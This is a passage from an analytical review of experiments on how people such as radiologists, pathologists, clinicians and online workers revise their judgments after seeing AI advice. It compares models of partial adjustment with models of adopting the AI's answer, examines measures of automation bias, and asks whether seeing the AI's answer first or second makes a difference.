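Kovach and colleagues argue that inertial updating is consistent with the 78.6% of judgments that stayed the same. Using only the accuracy of the participants and the AI, they calculate that this share could be anywhere from 55.7% to 85% under the model. But they also report how often participants and the AI agreed. At that rate, if people keep their judgment when the verdict matches it and always change it when it doesn't, only about 63% of judgments should stay the same. Allowing for the participants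 who never changed their judgments adds about 3 points.

In its simple form, the model also doesn't allow anyone to cross 50%. A participant who starts below 50% and moves part of the way towards it is still below 50%, so under the model the share of judgments on the correct side could not have risen from 62% to 66%. The formula describes average movement well, but it rules out the reversals that turn a correct leaning into a wrong one.

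Both problems shrink if *w* is a share of people instead of a weight within each judgment. Suppose that after a contradictory verdict, 44% of participants keep their initial judgment and 56% replace it with probabilities that average 50%. The average final judgment is still exactly what the formula gives, but 79% of judgments (62.5% + 0.44 × 37.5%) now stay the same, compared with the observed 78.6%. Some of those who replace their initial judgment can also end up well past 50%, as some participants must have done.

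The close match may be partly luck, since it depends on treating all participants and photographs alike. The contraction rule's weight of 0.70 is ambiguous in the same way. The dual-hurdle model was designed for this problem, but it works only with numerical advice.

### What would count as adopting a verdict?

To calculate the weight of advice for a verdict, we first have to choose a probability to represent it. For example, a participant might start at 10%, see "Over 21" and end at 73%. If the verdict counts as 100%, she has moved 63 of the 90 points towards it and her weight is 0.7, which looks like partial adjustment. But the AI was right in 73% of the cases in which it said "Over 21", so she should also have said 73% if she had ignored the photograph and relied entirely on the AI's record. If the verdict counts as 73%, her weight is 1.

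A final probability in the middle of the scale is no evidence that someone kept part of their own judgment. Participants who did not know the AI's success rates guessed afterwards that its "Over 21" verdicts had been right 65% of the time, so someone who adopted those verdicts wholesale might well have reported about 65%.

Counting a move across 50% as adoption would also include a change from 48% to 52%, which could be accidental, but exclude a change from 2% to 45%. The rule shows whether the verdict changed which answer the person favoured, which matters if an action depends on the answer, but not whether they replaced their own judgment.

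A better test would compare the final judgments of people who started in different places. If people replace their judgment with the AI's, their final probability should not depend on their initial one. In Kovach and colleagues' data, final judgments rose by at least 0.7 points for each additional point in the initial judgment. So not everyone adopted the AI's judgment wholesale, though wholesale adoption could still have occurred in a minority of cases.

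### Radiologists who saw the AI's probabilities

Adoption is easier to define when the AI also gives a probability. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to estimate the probability that patients had various abnormalities on a chest X-ray. In some conditions, the radiologists saw the probabilities an AI system had calculated from the same image. Five chest specialists provided the standard for judging accuracy.

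The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions reduced the average distance between their probabilities and the AI's by 18.3%, but did not make them more accurate on average.

To study revisions of the same case, Agarwal and colleagues used 11,420 pairs of readings, one with the AI and one without. They fitted a version of the quasi-Bayesian model:

log-odds of final judgment = *b* × strength of the AI's evidence + *d* × log-odds of initial judgment.

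In the best-fitting version, the weight on the AI's evidence (*b*) was 0.26 and the weight on the radiologists' own assessment (*d*) was 0.88, so they underused the AI's evidence relative to their own. Suppose an abnormality is present in 20% of patients, a radiologist puts its probability at 10%, and the AI says 50%. The AI's prediction raises the odds fourfold, from 1 to 4 at the usual rate to 1 to 1. A Bayesian who treated it as independent evidence would raise the radiologist's 10% to 31%, but the fitted formula gives 17%.

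Even a modest adjustment toward the AI's probability can be a mistake, because the AI and the radiologist are assessing the same X-ray. If the AI gave a probability of 50% because of a faint shadow, the radiologist may have already taken that shadow into account. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists updated as if the AI's evidence were independent of their own. When the AI's probability was in the middle of the scale, its assistance made them less accurate. So a person can give the AI too little weight overall and still be misled by it in particular cases.

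Agarwal and colleagues also found that AI assistance harmed radiologists who had been confident that an abnormality was absent and helped those who had been unsure. As in the pathology experiment, ordinary variation between readings could explain part of this pattern, because the cases are sorted by the radiologist's own unaided answer. Sorting by the AI's prediction avoids this problem, so the finding that uncertain AI predictions cause harm is more convincing.

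Kovach and colleagues re-analysed these data and found a pattern similar to their own. When the AI was fairly certain, radiologists moved further if the AI contradicted an extreme initial judgment than if their initial judgment was moderate. They call the evidence suggestive, and variation between readings may again have contributed.

The published averages don't show how often a radiologist adopted the AI's probability outright. Agarwal and colleagues estimated a separate weight for each radiologist and found that the weights differed, but each weight is still an average over many cases.

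The individual readings are public, however, and *A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how to use them. In two of the three experimental designs, the same person read the same case with and without the AI. In one of these, 33 radiologists read each of their 60 cases four times, at least two weeks apart. Two of the four readings were without AI, one with the patient's clinical history and one without it. Comparing those two would show roughly how much probabilities drift without AI. Researchers could then check whether readings made with AI cluster at the AI's probability more often than drift would predict.

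### Clinicians who ignore the AI, and clinicians it misleads

*AI adoption by human experts* shows how much people who ignore advice can affect the average response to it. Physicians stated their beliefs about patients in written case descriptions before and after seeing a diagnostic signal. The signal was equally accurate for everyone, but it was presented to some physicians as an AI prediction and to others as the result of a dipstick test. The paper reports that physicians updated their beliefs 41% less in response to the AI prediction than to the dipstick result, and that roughly a third of them largely ignored the AI.

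Physicians who ignored the AI could account for most of the difference. If a third of physicians did not respond to the AI and everyone would have responded to the dipstick test, the average update would be 33% smaller even if the other two-thirds trusted both equally. For the average update to be 41% smaller, those two-thirds would need to update only about 12% less than they would for a dipstick test. A wrong AI prediction might then have no effect on a third of physicians and affect the rest nearly as much as a wrong test result would.

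Unlike the previous experiments, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) made the AI wrong on purpose. Hospital clinicians in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They saw predictions from a standard AI model for some patients and from a systematically biased one for others.

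Jabbour and colleagues report that clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw a biased model's predictions. It rose by 4.4 points when they saw the standard model's predictions with explanations. Explanations did not offset the drop caused by the biased model.

The study by Jabbour and colleagues is strong evidence that wrong predictions cause wrong diagnoses, but it gives little information about how far the clinicians' probabilities moved. They measured accuracy as the share of assessments with a correct diagnosis, so a slight shift in probability and a complete reversal could each count as one wrong diagnosis.

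## What do switches between categories show, and what do they hide?

A pathologist who estimates a percentage can move partway toward the AI's figure, but one who must call a lesion benign or malignant has no answer in between. An experimenter who collects only benign-or-malignant answers can see whether the pathologist kept her own answer or switched to the AI's, but not how far her opinion moved.

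Suppose the lesion is malignant, and she gives that answer a probability of 0.65. The AI calls it benign, and its track record implies a probability of only 0.20 that the lesion is malignant. If she gives the AI's advice a weight of 0.4, her new probability is

0.65 − 0.4 × (0.65 − 0.20) = 0.47.

She now thinks benign is slightly more likely, so she switches. The experimenter records a complete change of answer, just as if she had discarded her own opinion and taken the AI's. A more confident colleague who starts at 0.90 and gives the AI the same weight ends at 0.62. His opinion has moved 28 points and hers only 18, but he still answers "malignant", so the AI seems to have had no effect on him.

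With a weight of 0.4, everyone who starts between 0.50 and 0.70 switches, and everyone who starts higher does not. If the people who are initially right have probabilities spread evenly between 0.50 and 1, 40% of them switch, although none has adopted the AI's judgment. A group in which 40% copy the AI and 60% ignore it would produce the same data. The switch rate matches the weight here only by coincidence, since a weight of 0.2 would make 15% switch and a weight of 0.5 would make 60% switch. The switch rate therefore depends on both how sure people were initially and how much weight they gave the advice.

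Whether a person switches also depends on how probable they must think an answer is before they give it. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, asked 50 people without medical training to judge 15 skin lesions with help from an AI. Only three were cancer, and participants knew that cancer was the less likely answer, but their initial judgment was "cancer" 59% of the time. Someone who says "cancer" at any probability above 0.3 would still say it if their estimate fell to 0.47.

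### Negative consultations and their denominators

Medical researchers have long counted switches from right to wrong as negative consultations. The word "consultation" comes from doctors' use of early diagnostic software. Most studies of this software had tested only its accuracy, but *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* (Friedman, Elstein and Wolf, 1999) examined how much consulting it improved clinicians' own diagnostic hypotheses. Comparing a clinician's answers before and after a consultation also lets researchers count the cases in which it did harm.

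*Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study of a diagnostic system in which clinicians abandoned their own correct decision for the system's wrong advice in 6% of cases. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt's 2012 review of automation bias gives a range of 6 to 11%, which includes the 7% rate in the tumour-cell experiment.

Like that 7%, such figures are usually shares of all cases, including the many in which wrong advice could not have misled anyone. Cao and colleagues' results show how much the denominator matters. Their AI was wrong about three of the 15 lesions, and participants switched from a correct answer to its wrong one 46 times. That is

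- 6% of all 750 decisions,
- 31% of the 150 decisions in which the AI was wrong, and
- 53% of the 86 decisions in which a participant who was initially right received wrong advice.

The first figure is at the bottom of Goddard and colleagues' range, but wrong advice misled participants in more than half of the cases where it could have misled them.

A hospital that wants to know how many errors an AI system will cause needs the share of all cases in which the AI causes an error. But that share is a poor measure of how easily people are misled, because it also falls when the AI makes fewer mistakes. If Cao and colleagues' AI had been wrong about one lesion instead of three, and participants had been just as easy to mislead, the share would have dropped to about 2% of all decisions.

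### Do people follow correct advice more often than wrong advice?

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and chose again. The AI was correct about 73% of the time. When it disagreed with a participant's first choice, the participant switched in 48% of cases if the AI was correct and 34% if it was wrong.

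Probably few of these switches were slips or spontaneous changes of mind. When the AI agreed with the first choice, participants changed their answer in only 0.68% of cases. Agreement probably discouraged some switches, so the rate without advice is probably higher, but it is unlikely to be close to 34%.

The gap between 48% and 34% may mean that participants could sometimes tell when the AI was wrong, but it could also reflect how sure they were of their first answers. People tend to be surer of their correct answers than of their wrong ones. In the example above, everyone who starts below 0.70 switches. If 34% of the participants who were right and 48% of those who were wrong had started below 0.70, they would have switched at the rates Spillner and colleagues found, even while giving all advice the same weight. Spillner and colleagues did not ask for probabilities, so they cannot rule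 this out. They found that participants who had taken longer over their first choice were less likely to switch.

Some participants also saw an explanation of the AI's suggestion. Among those with no previous experience of AI who saw a written explanation, 77% switched when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong. The explanation seems to have made the AI more persuasive without helping these participants judge its advice. It could have done so by moving everyone's opinion a little further or by convincing more people to defer to the AI, and either would raise the switch rate.

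*Beyond AI advice* combines ten datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people were wrong and the advice was correct, they adopted it 34% of the time; when they were right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer 80% of the time. People were right and received wrong advice in 13% of all cases, so they changed a correct answer after wrong advice in less than 3% of all cases.

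The study describes these choices with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Here, a "hit" is a switch to correct advice and a "false alarm" is a switch to wrong advice. If *H* and *F* are the rates of each, then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve. The first quantity, *d*′, measures how well people distinguish correct advice from wrong advice, and is 0 if they follow both equally often. The second, *c*, measures their general reluctance to follow advice. It is positive if they tend to reject advice and negative if they tend to accept it.

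The table applies these formulas to the overall rates in the three studies. Cao and colleagues' totals imply that participants followed the AI's advice in about 150 of the 289 cases in which they were initially wrong and the AI was right.

| Task | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | Misled, as a share of all decisions | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten combined datasets | 34% | 20% | 3% | 0.43 | 0.63 |
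| Predicting student dropout | 48% | 34% | about 5% | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Judging skin lesions | about 52% | 53% | 6% | about 0 | about −0.1 |

In the first two rows, people were about equally good at telling correct advice from wrong advice, but those predicting student dropout were much more willing to follow advice. A *d*′ of 0.43 is low. Given one correct and one wrong piece of advice, someone with that ability would identify the correct one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The participants judging skin lesions showed no such ability, but their result rests on only three lesions that the AI got wrong.

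*Beyond AI advice* uses the two rates to predict how accurate people will be with an AI's help. If *p* is the person's accuracy alone and *a* is the AI's, accuracy with advice is

*pa* + *p*(1 − *a*)(1 − *F*) + (1 − *p*)*aH*.

The formula's three terms cover cases where the person and the AI are both right, where the person is right and rejects wrong advice, and where the person is wrong and accepts correct advice. Spillner and colleagues' participants were right 65.5% of the time on their own. With their switch rates and the AI's 73% accuracy, the formula gives a final accuracy of 71.6%, close to the 72.3% they achieved.

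The formula needs only the two switch rates, which partial adjustment can produce as easily as adoption can, so this success does not show that people accept or reject advice as a whole. A positive *d*′ also does not prove that people examined the advice, because their confidence in their own answers can create the same gap between hits and false alarms.

*Beyond AI advice* also gives an idea of how often people and an AI make the same mistake separately. It proposes that a person and an AI judge each case independently, and that a second person decides when they disagree. When the first person was right and the AI was wrong, the second person, who had not seen the AI's advice, gave the AI's wrong answer 53% of the time. Matching categories, like matching numbers, therefore need to be compared with a baseline from people working without AI advice.

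### Scales with more than two categories

A scale with more than two ordered categories leaves room for a compromise. Radiologists rate breast images on a scale called BI-RADS, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System. In the studies below, categories 1 and 2 mean benign, 3 is intermediate, and 4 and 5 mean that cancer is suspected. Suppose the correct category is 2 and an AI suggests 5. Radiologists who adopt its suggestion will answer 5, while those who adjust partway will answer 3 or 4. The conflicting suggestion might also unsettle or distract radiologists without drawing them towards any particular answer. They would then make more mistakes of every kind, including some 1s, which are further from the AI's suggestion than the correct answer is.

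The test works only if the AI is off by at least two categories. If the correct category is 2 and the AI suggests 3, no category lies between them, so a small shift can look like adoption. Before seeing the AI's suggestion, a radiologist might place an image at 2.4 on an imaginary continuous scale of suspicion and report 2. If she then gives the AI's 3 a weight of 0.4, she moves to 2.64 and reports 3, the same as the AI.

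Intermediate answers also need to be compared with unaided ones, because people often miss by one category on their own. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) collected 2,230 readings from ten doctors training in radiology. Without AI, 46.6% of the readings matched the category experts had agreed on, and another 42% were exactly one category away.

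When categories have no order, as with different diagnoses, people can't move partway toward the AI's answer, but their switches can still reveal disruption if they are free to give a third answer. Some experiments don't allow a third answer. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) used transcripts from a television quiz in which three contestants claimed to be the same person. Participants guessed who was telling the truth, saw an AI's guess, and could then either keep their own or switch to the AI's. Participants whom the AI had made doubt their first choice, but who didn't believe the AI either, could not pick the third contestant.

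### Mammograms with a wrong suggestion

In the best-known experiment with BI-RADS categories, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings after a correct suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
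|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop is very large, and copying alone could explain it. Suppose a radiologist copies the suggestion with probability *k* and otherwise gives the rating she would have given alone, which is correct with probability *u*. Her accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)*u* after a correct suggestion and (1 − *k*)*u* after a wrong one, so the difference is *k*. On this model, the inexperienced radiologists copied about 60% of suggestions, the moderately experienced 57% and the very experienced 37%. Their accuracy without help would have been 49%, 57% and 72%, a plausible progression.

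But the model's fit does not prove that the radiologists copied the suggestions. The model relies on the assumption that the mammograms with wrong suggestions were as easy to rate as the others, and Dratsch and colleagues had no unaided ratings to check this. Partial adjustment would also fit the data if many of the wrong suggestions were only one category away from the correct one.

Counting how often the radiologists chose each wrong category would help to separate the two explanations, but the published abstract gives accuracy and an average "degree of bias" instead. The bias score shows that inexperienced radiologists followed suggestions that were too high more than the two more experienced groups did (4.0, compared with 2.4 and 1.2). It does not show how many of their wrong ratings matched the suggestion exactly and how many fell short of it.

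In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats simulated reading experiments more as a source of hypotheses than as firm evidence of harm. Dratsch and colleagues' results suggest that wrong advice can cause many errors, but the effect may be larger or smaller in ordinary practice, since radiologists might find the mistakes of an AI in clinical use harder or easier to spot.

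### Residents and written cases

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) avoided one of these problems by using the same cases for correct and wrong advice. ChatGPT wrote 15 descriptions of fictional patients with breast findings, and two radiologists checked the descriptions. Each case had one version with a suitable AI estimate of the cancer risk and one with an estimate that differed from it by 33 to 80 percentage points. Each estimate came with a statement of how the AI interpreted the case. Twenty radiology residents saw one randomly chosen version of each case, then gave a BI-RADS category and recommended what to do next.

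Wrong estimates hardly affected the ten advanced residents, whose recommendations were correct in 90.7% of cases with a suitable estimate and 89.3% with a wrong one. Among the ten early-stage residents, the figure fell from 77.3% to 45.3% overall and from 92% to 48% in cases of cancer.

The effect on the early-stage residents' BI-RADS categories was smaller. They chose a wrong category in 32 of 75 answers when the AI's estimate was suitable and in 46 of 75 when it was wrong. The 32 mistakes made with suitable estimates cannot have come from following wrong advice, so many of the 46 would probably have occurred without it.

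Dusunceli Atman and colleagues define automation bias as a resident giving the same answer as the AI's wrong suggestion. They treat any other answer as correct, although it could be wrong in a different way. Residents chose from five BI-RADS categories, which the researchers combined into three groups before scoring the answers. The published tables report only whether answers were correct, so readers cannot see which wrong categories the residents chose.

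Even the full distribution could not have distinguished adoption from partial adjustment in many of the cases, because there was no group between the correct one and the wrong one the AI advised. This was true of all five intermediate-risk cases, where any wrong group was next to the correct one. It was also true of the researchers' example of a benign case, which was paired with an intermediate estimate.

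The residents' recommendations might be more informative. Their options included annual screening, short-term follow-up and biopsy, in order of increasing concern. If a patient needed a biopsy and the AI rated her cancer risk very low, a resident who adopted that rating would recommend annual screening, while one who compromised might recommend short-term follow-up. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues score both as incorrect, but they offer the data on request, so others could look for the difference.

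One result from Dusunceli Atman and colleagues suggests that advice can influence part of a judgment and leave the rest unchanged. When residents saw a wrong estimate but still chose the correct BI-RADS group, 19.4% of them recommended the action that fitted the AI's estimate. The researchers conclude that trainees may keep their own view of the findings but follow the AI on what to do. That is plausible, but some residents may not have known which action went with the category. The share who made the same mistake after a correct estimate would help to show how many.

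### Influence without a switch

People who keep their answer may still become less sure of it. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, allowed for this in a study of 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones, who looked for fractures and other abnormalities in X-rays of the arm and hand. After seeing the AI's diagnosis, participants could say that it had changed their mind, had not changed it, or had made them reconsider without changing it. Students said they had changed their mind 32.7% of the time and had reconsidered 27.0% of the time, compared with 19.3% and 12.9% for qualified radiographers. A count of switches alone would have grouped those who reconsidered with those the AI had not influenced.

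These answers cover both correct and wrong advice, and people can reconsider without becoming less sure. On the nine of 21 examinations that the AI got wrong, students' accuracy fell from 59.0% before they saw any AI output to 49.4% afterwards, and qualified radiographers' fell from 68.6% to 64.3%. These are net changes, so they understate how many people the AI misled if others switched from wrong to right. They also rest on fewer than 100 final decisions.

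Confidence ratings measure adjustment more directly than switches do. Cao and colleagues' participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100 before and after seeing the AI's answer. Their confidence rose by an average of 14 points when the AI agreed with them. It fell when the AI disagreed, most of all among those who kept their answer. Partial adjustment predicts this fall for people like the pathologist's colleague, who went from 0.90 to 0.62 and still said "malignant".

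Cîrlig and colleagues showed residents their original ratings together with the output of a working AI system, four weeks after their first session. The residents changed the BI-RADS category in 9.7% of readings and only their confidence in another 14.6%. They attributed 83% of the confidence-only changes to trusting the AI over their initial judgment. No group reread the images without AI, so a second look alone might explain some of these changes. Most changes in confidence were increases, which could entrench a mistake if the AI makes the same one.

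The confidence of people who switch can help show whether they adopted the AI's judgment. The pathologist who moved from 0.65 to 0.47 would be only 53% sure of her new answer, 12 points less than she was of her old one. If she had adopted the AI's judgment outright, she would be 80% sure, an increase of 15 points. Cao and colleagues' participants were on average 2 points less confident after switching. Someone who started at 65% would then be 63% sure of the new answer, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.6 on the AI's advice.

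That average could come from large partial adjustments by everyone, or from a mixture of people who adopted the AI's judgment and people who moved just far enough to change sides. The changes varied widely, with a standard deviation of 25 points, and the average includes switches to correct advice. Participants may not have used the scale as a probability, either. The individual ratings could narrow the possibilities, because two of the study's four groups saw the AI's confidence as a percentage. If switchers in those groups often repeated that percentage, they probably adopted the AI's judgment along with its answer. Ratings just above 50 would point to partial adjustment.

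## Does it matter whether a person sees the AI's answer first?

In two-stage experiments, people answer before seeing the AI's answer, so researchers can measure how far they then move from their first answer. People in AI-first experiments can start from the AI's answer instead. The order may also change how people use the advice. For example, a pathologist who has just entered an estimate of 50 has a reason to defend it, and revising it means reopening a case she had finished.

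### Specialists who saw the AI's output first or second

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the two orders directly. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. An AI system gave its confidence that each finding was present, and flagged those at 60% or higher. Eleven radiologists saw this output together with the X-ray. The other eight made their own diagnoses first, then saw the output and could revise their diagnoses.

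Radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately reported 71% of the findings it had flagged, compared with 65% in the other group. The evidence for a difference is modest (one-sided p = 0.07), as expected with so few participants.

The radiologists who diagnosed first changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses after seeing the AI's flags, and kept about 95% of those that disagreed with the flags. The published counts imply that they had already reported about 61% of the flagged findings before they saw any flags. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the flags raised that figure by about 4 percentage points for radiologists who diagnosed first and about 10 for those who saw the flags first. Nearly half of the flags were wrong, judging by the majority verdict of 10 to 13 other radiologists, so agreeing with the AI more often did little for accuracy.

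Fogliato and colleagues attribute the difference between the groups to anchoring, but the radiologists do not seem to have anchored on the AI's numbers. If the AI-first group had started from the AI's confidence and adjusted too little, their estimates of how likely each finding was should have been closer to it than the other group's. For findings that the AI flagged and the radiologists reported, the estimates averaged 89% in the AI-first group and 90% in the other, and differed from the AI's confidence by 15 and 16 points. This comparison is not decisive, because it omits flagged findings that the radiologists rejected.

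The flags themselves seem to have mattered more. In the AI-first group, radiologists reported 20% of findings when the AI's confidence was just below the 60% threshold and 48% when it was just above. In the other group, the figures were 25% and 40%. Those radiologists seldom revised anything, so much of their 15-point rise probably reflects real differences between the X-rays. That leaves roughly 13 points of the AI-first group's 28-point rise for the effect of seeing a flag at the start.

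Radiologists may have accepted the AI's verdict when they saw a flag, or they may just have looked at a finding they would otherwise have skipped in a list of 33. Another result from Fogliato and colleagues fits the second explanation. Radiologists reported 76% of flagged findings that were not critical to the animal's health when they saw the AI's answer first, and 65% when they saw it second. The order made very little difference for critical findings (67% and 65%), which a radiologist would presumably check anyway.

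### Other tasks, other results

Experiments have had mixed results on whether people follow an AI's answer less when they see it after making their own decision. Fogliato and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which deciding first reduced reliance on wrong advice, and an earlier one of their own in which order made no detectable difference. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 300 people predicting student dropout to one order or the other. The AI was wrong for four of the 15 students, and people who decided first accepted its wrong predictions more often than people who saw its answer first.

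Some of them would have made the same mistakes unaided, but that should have been equally common in both groups, so it cannot explain the difference. Perhaps participants who decided first noticed how often the AI agreed with them and trusted it more as a result. The veterinary radiologists, by contrast, were specialists who had already worked through a long list of findings and had more reason to consider their judgments final.

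Order can also matter after people have stated a judgment. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 participants rated four products from their descriptions, then saw an AI summary of customer reviews and a set of actual reviews, in either order. They rated the product again after each. On a five-point scale, the AI summary shifted ratings toward the opinion it presented by about 0.9 points when it came before the reviews and by 0.4 when it came after them.

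Everyone had already given a rating, so this effect cannot be due to people lacking a prior opinion. Wang and colleagues describe it as anchoring on the first source. But a summary of reviews is also less informative to someone who has just read some, and reviews moved ratings by similar amounts whether they came first or second. "AI first" can therefore mean before a person's own judgment or before the other evidence, and an experiment that changes both at once cannot show which matters.

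### More time to disagree

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) always showed participants the AI's answer before they decided, and varied how long they had to move away from it. In the first experiment, 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass or fail a class. The workers practised on 15 students and learned that the AI was 85% accurate. It was that accurate on the practice cases, but only 66.5% accurate on the set from which the test cases came.

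The test covered 36 students, each shown with the AI's prediction. For eight of them, Rastogi and colleagues reversed a correct prediction. They chose cases of medium difficulty so that participants had some chance of noticing the mistake. Each participant had 10 seconds per student in one block of trials, and 15, 20 and 25 seconds in the others, in random order.

Participants disagreed with 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25 seconds. Disagreement with the other predictions stayed near 10% regardless of the time limit, which is so low that Collins suspects an error in the chart.

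Rastogi and colleagues interpret the rise as adjustment away from an anchor. They draw on a theory that adjusting takes time and effort, so people stop when a better answer no longer seems worth it. A participant who starts from the AI's "pass" might still lean towards it after 10 seconds with the student's record, but have adjusted enough to say "fail" after 25 seconds.

People may simply be right more often when they have more time, whether or not they have seen an AI's answer. With only two possible answers, being right is the same as disagreeing with a reversed prediction, so this could produce the same effect. Ruling it out would require a group that worked without the AI under the same range of time limits. The estimated effect is imprecise, at 1 percentage point of extra disagreement per second with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8. Röseler and colleagues also failed to confirm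 a similar prediction with ordinary anchors.

The second experiment, with 479 participants, gives further reason for doubt. This time participants could see three facts about each student that the AI lacked, and some participants worked without the AI. The table shows how often each group was right when the AI was wrong and had low confidence.

| Group | Time per case | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
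| No AI | 25 seconds | 61.8% |
| AI | about 18 seconds | 36.4% |
| AI | 10 or 25 seconds, at random | 36.2% |
| AI | 25 seconds | 37.5% |
| AI, with its confidence shown as "low" | 25 seconds | 43.8% |

Giving people 25 seconds instead of an average of 17.5 raised accuracy by about 1 point, compared with the 7 or 8 expected from the rate found in the first experiment. Telling people that the AI had low confidence added another 6 points, with no further increase in time. Lack of a reason to doubt the AI seems to have limited these participants more than lack of time did.

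### Following an AI described as 85% accurate

Collins objects that disagreement cannot show whether people adjust from the AI's answer or defer to it, rejecting it only when they see a clear reason to. Extra time would increase disagreement in either case, since people who defer would have longer to find such a reason. He also argues that following the AI was reasonable, since the researchers had said it was 85% accurate and the practice cases had confirmed it.

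Rastogi and colleagues' own model of biased judgment shows the force of this objection. Leaving aside any prior leaning, the odds a participant gives to the AI's answer are

*A*^*β* / *E*^*α*,

where *A* is the support that the AI's prediction gives its answer and *E* is the strength of the evidence against that answer in the student's record. Someone who weighs both properly has exponents of 1. Rastogi and colleagues define anchoring bias as a *β* above 1. Because a higher *β* makes agreement more likely, they use agreement as their measure of the bias.

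But agreement also depends on *A* and *E*. For an AI that is right 85% of the time, *A* is 85/15, or about 5.7. Suppose the AI says "pass", and in 10 seconds a participant notices some past failures that make "fail" three times as likely (*E* = 3). Her odds in favour of the AI's answer are 5.7/3 = 1.9, so she agrees with it. With 25 seconds she also notices many absences, and *E* rises to 8. The odds fall to 0.7, so she disagrees. The extra time changed her answer even though *β* was 1 throughout and she had no anchoring bias.

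The reversed predictions had reduced the AI's accuracy across the 36 test cases to 58%, which makes *A* only 1.4. If she had known this, she would have rejected the AI's answer after 10 seconds. She made her mistake because she believed the researchers, not because she gave the AI's prediction more weight than her information justified.

In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants learned that the AI was right 85% of the time, which was true of the images they judged. However, they made a choice before seeing its recommendation, so the experiment cannot show what happens when people see the AI's answer first.

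Researchers could use numerical answers to distinguish adjusting from deferring without collecting an initial judgment. Suppose many pathologists see an AI's wrong estimate of 80 for the same slide, with different time limits. If they start from 80 and adjust, extra time should move their answers gradually away from it. If they defer unless they find a reason not to, extra time should lead fewer of them to answer exactly 80 and more to give answers near those that pathologists give unaided. The average answer would move away from 80 in both cases, so the greater weight that Rosbach and colleagues' pathologists gave the AI under a countdown does not favour either account.

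### A control group in place of initial judgments

Rastogi and colleagues' second experiment shows that the AI's wrong answers did harm. Among people with 25 seconds per case, the 24-point gap in the table means that the wrong answers made people err on about 39% of the cases they would otherwise have got right, assuming that those answers never led anyone to the correct one.

Collins points out that people with the AI did much better than the control group when the AI was right. Overall accuracy was about 61% or 62% in every group.

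A control group can replace initial judgments because random assignment makes the groups alike on average. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) describes each person as having two potential decisions on a case, one with the AI and one without. An AI-first experiment reveals only one of these for each person and case. But the average difference between the two decisions equals the difference between their averages, and each group supplies one average.

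The same is not true of individual changes. Suppose that, without AI, half of a group of pathologists report 40 and half report 60. In a similar group that sees the AI's 80, half report 60 and half report 80. The average has risen by 20 points, and half the group now matches the AI. There are at least two ways this could have happened:

- Those who would have said 40 moved halfway to the AI's answer, and those who would have said 60 adopted it.
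- Those who would have said 40 adopted the AI's answer, and those who would have said 60 declined it.

Everyone was influenced in the first case, but only half were in the second. Adding more participants would not distinguish the two cases, because both produce the same answers in each group. The experiment shows how many extra exact matches the AI caused, but not who adopted its answer or whether the rest adjusted at all. With yes-or-no answers like those about students, even the number of people who adopted the AI's answer is unknown.

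Studies that only count errors need a control group too. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, defines over-reliance as being wrong when the AI's suggestion is wrong. By this definition, even the control group, which saw no suggestions, had an "over-reliance" rate. The rate was significantly higher in the groups that saw the AI's wrong suggestions, and only the difference can be due to the AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only negative consultations as over-reliance, so participants have to make an initial decision before they see the AI's answer.

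The control group should ideally have no experience with the AI during the experiment. If the same people alternate between cases with and without it, what they learn or stop doing when they have the AI may affect their answers when they don't. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes in behaviour.

### Teachers who saw 7% or 87%

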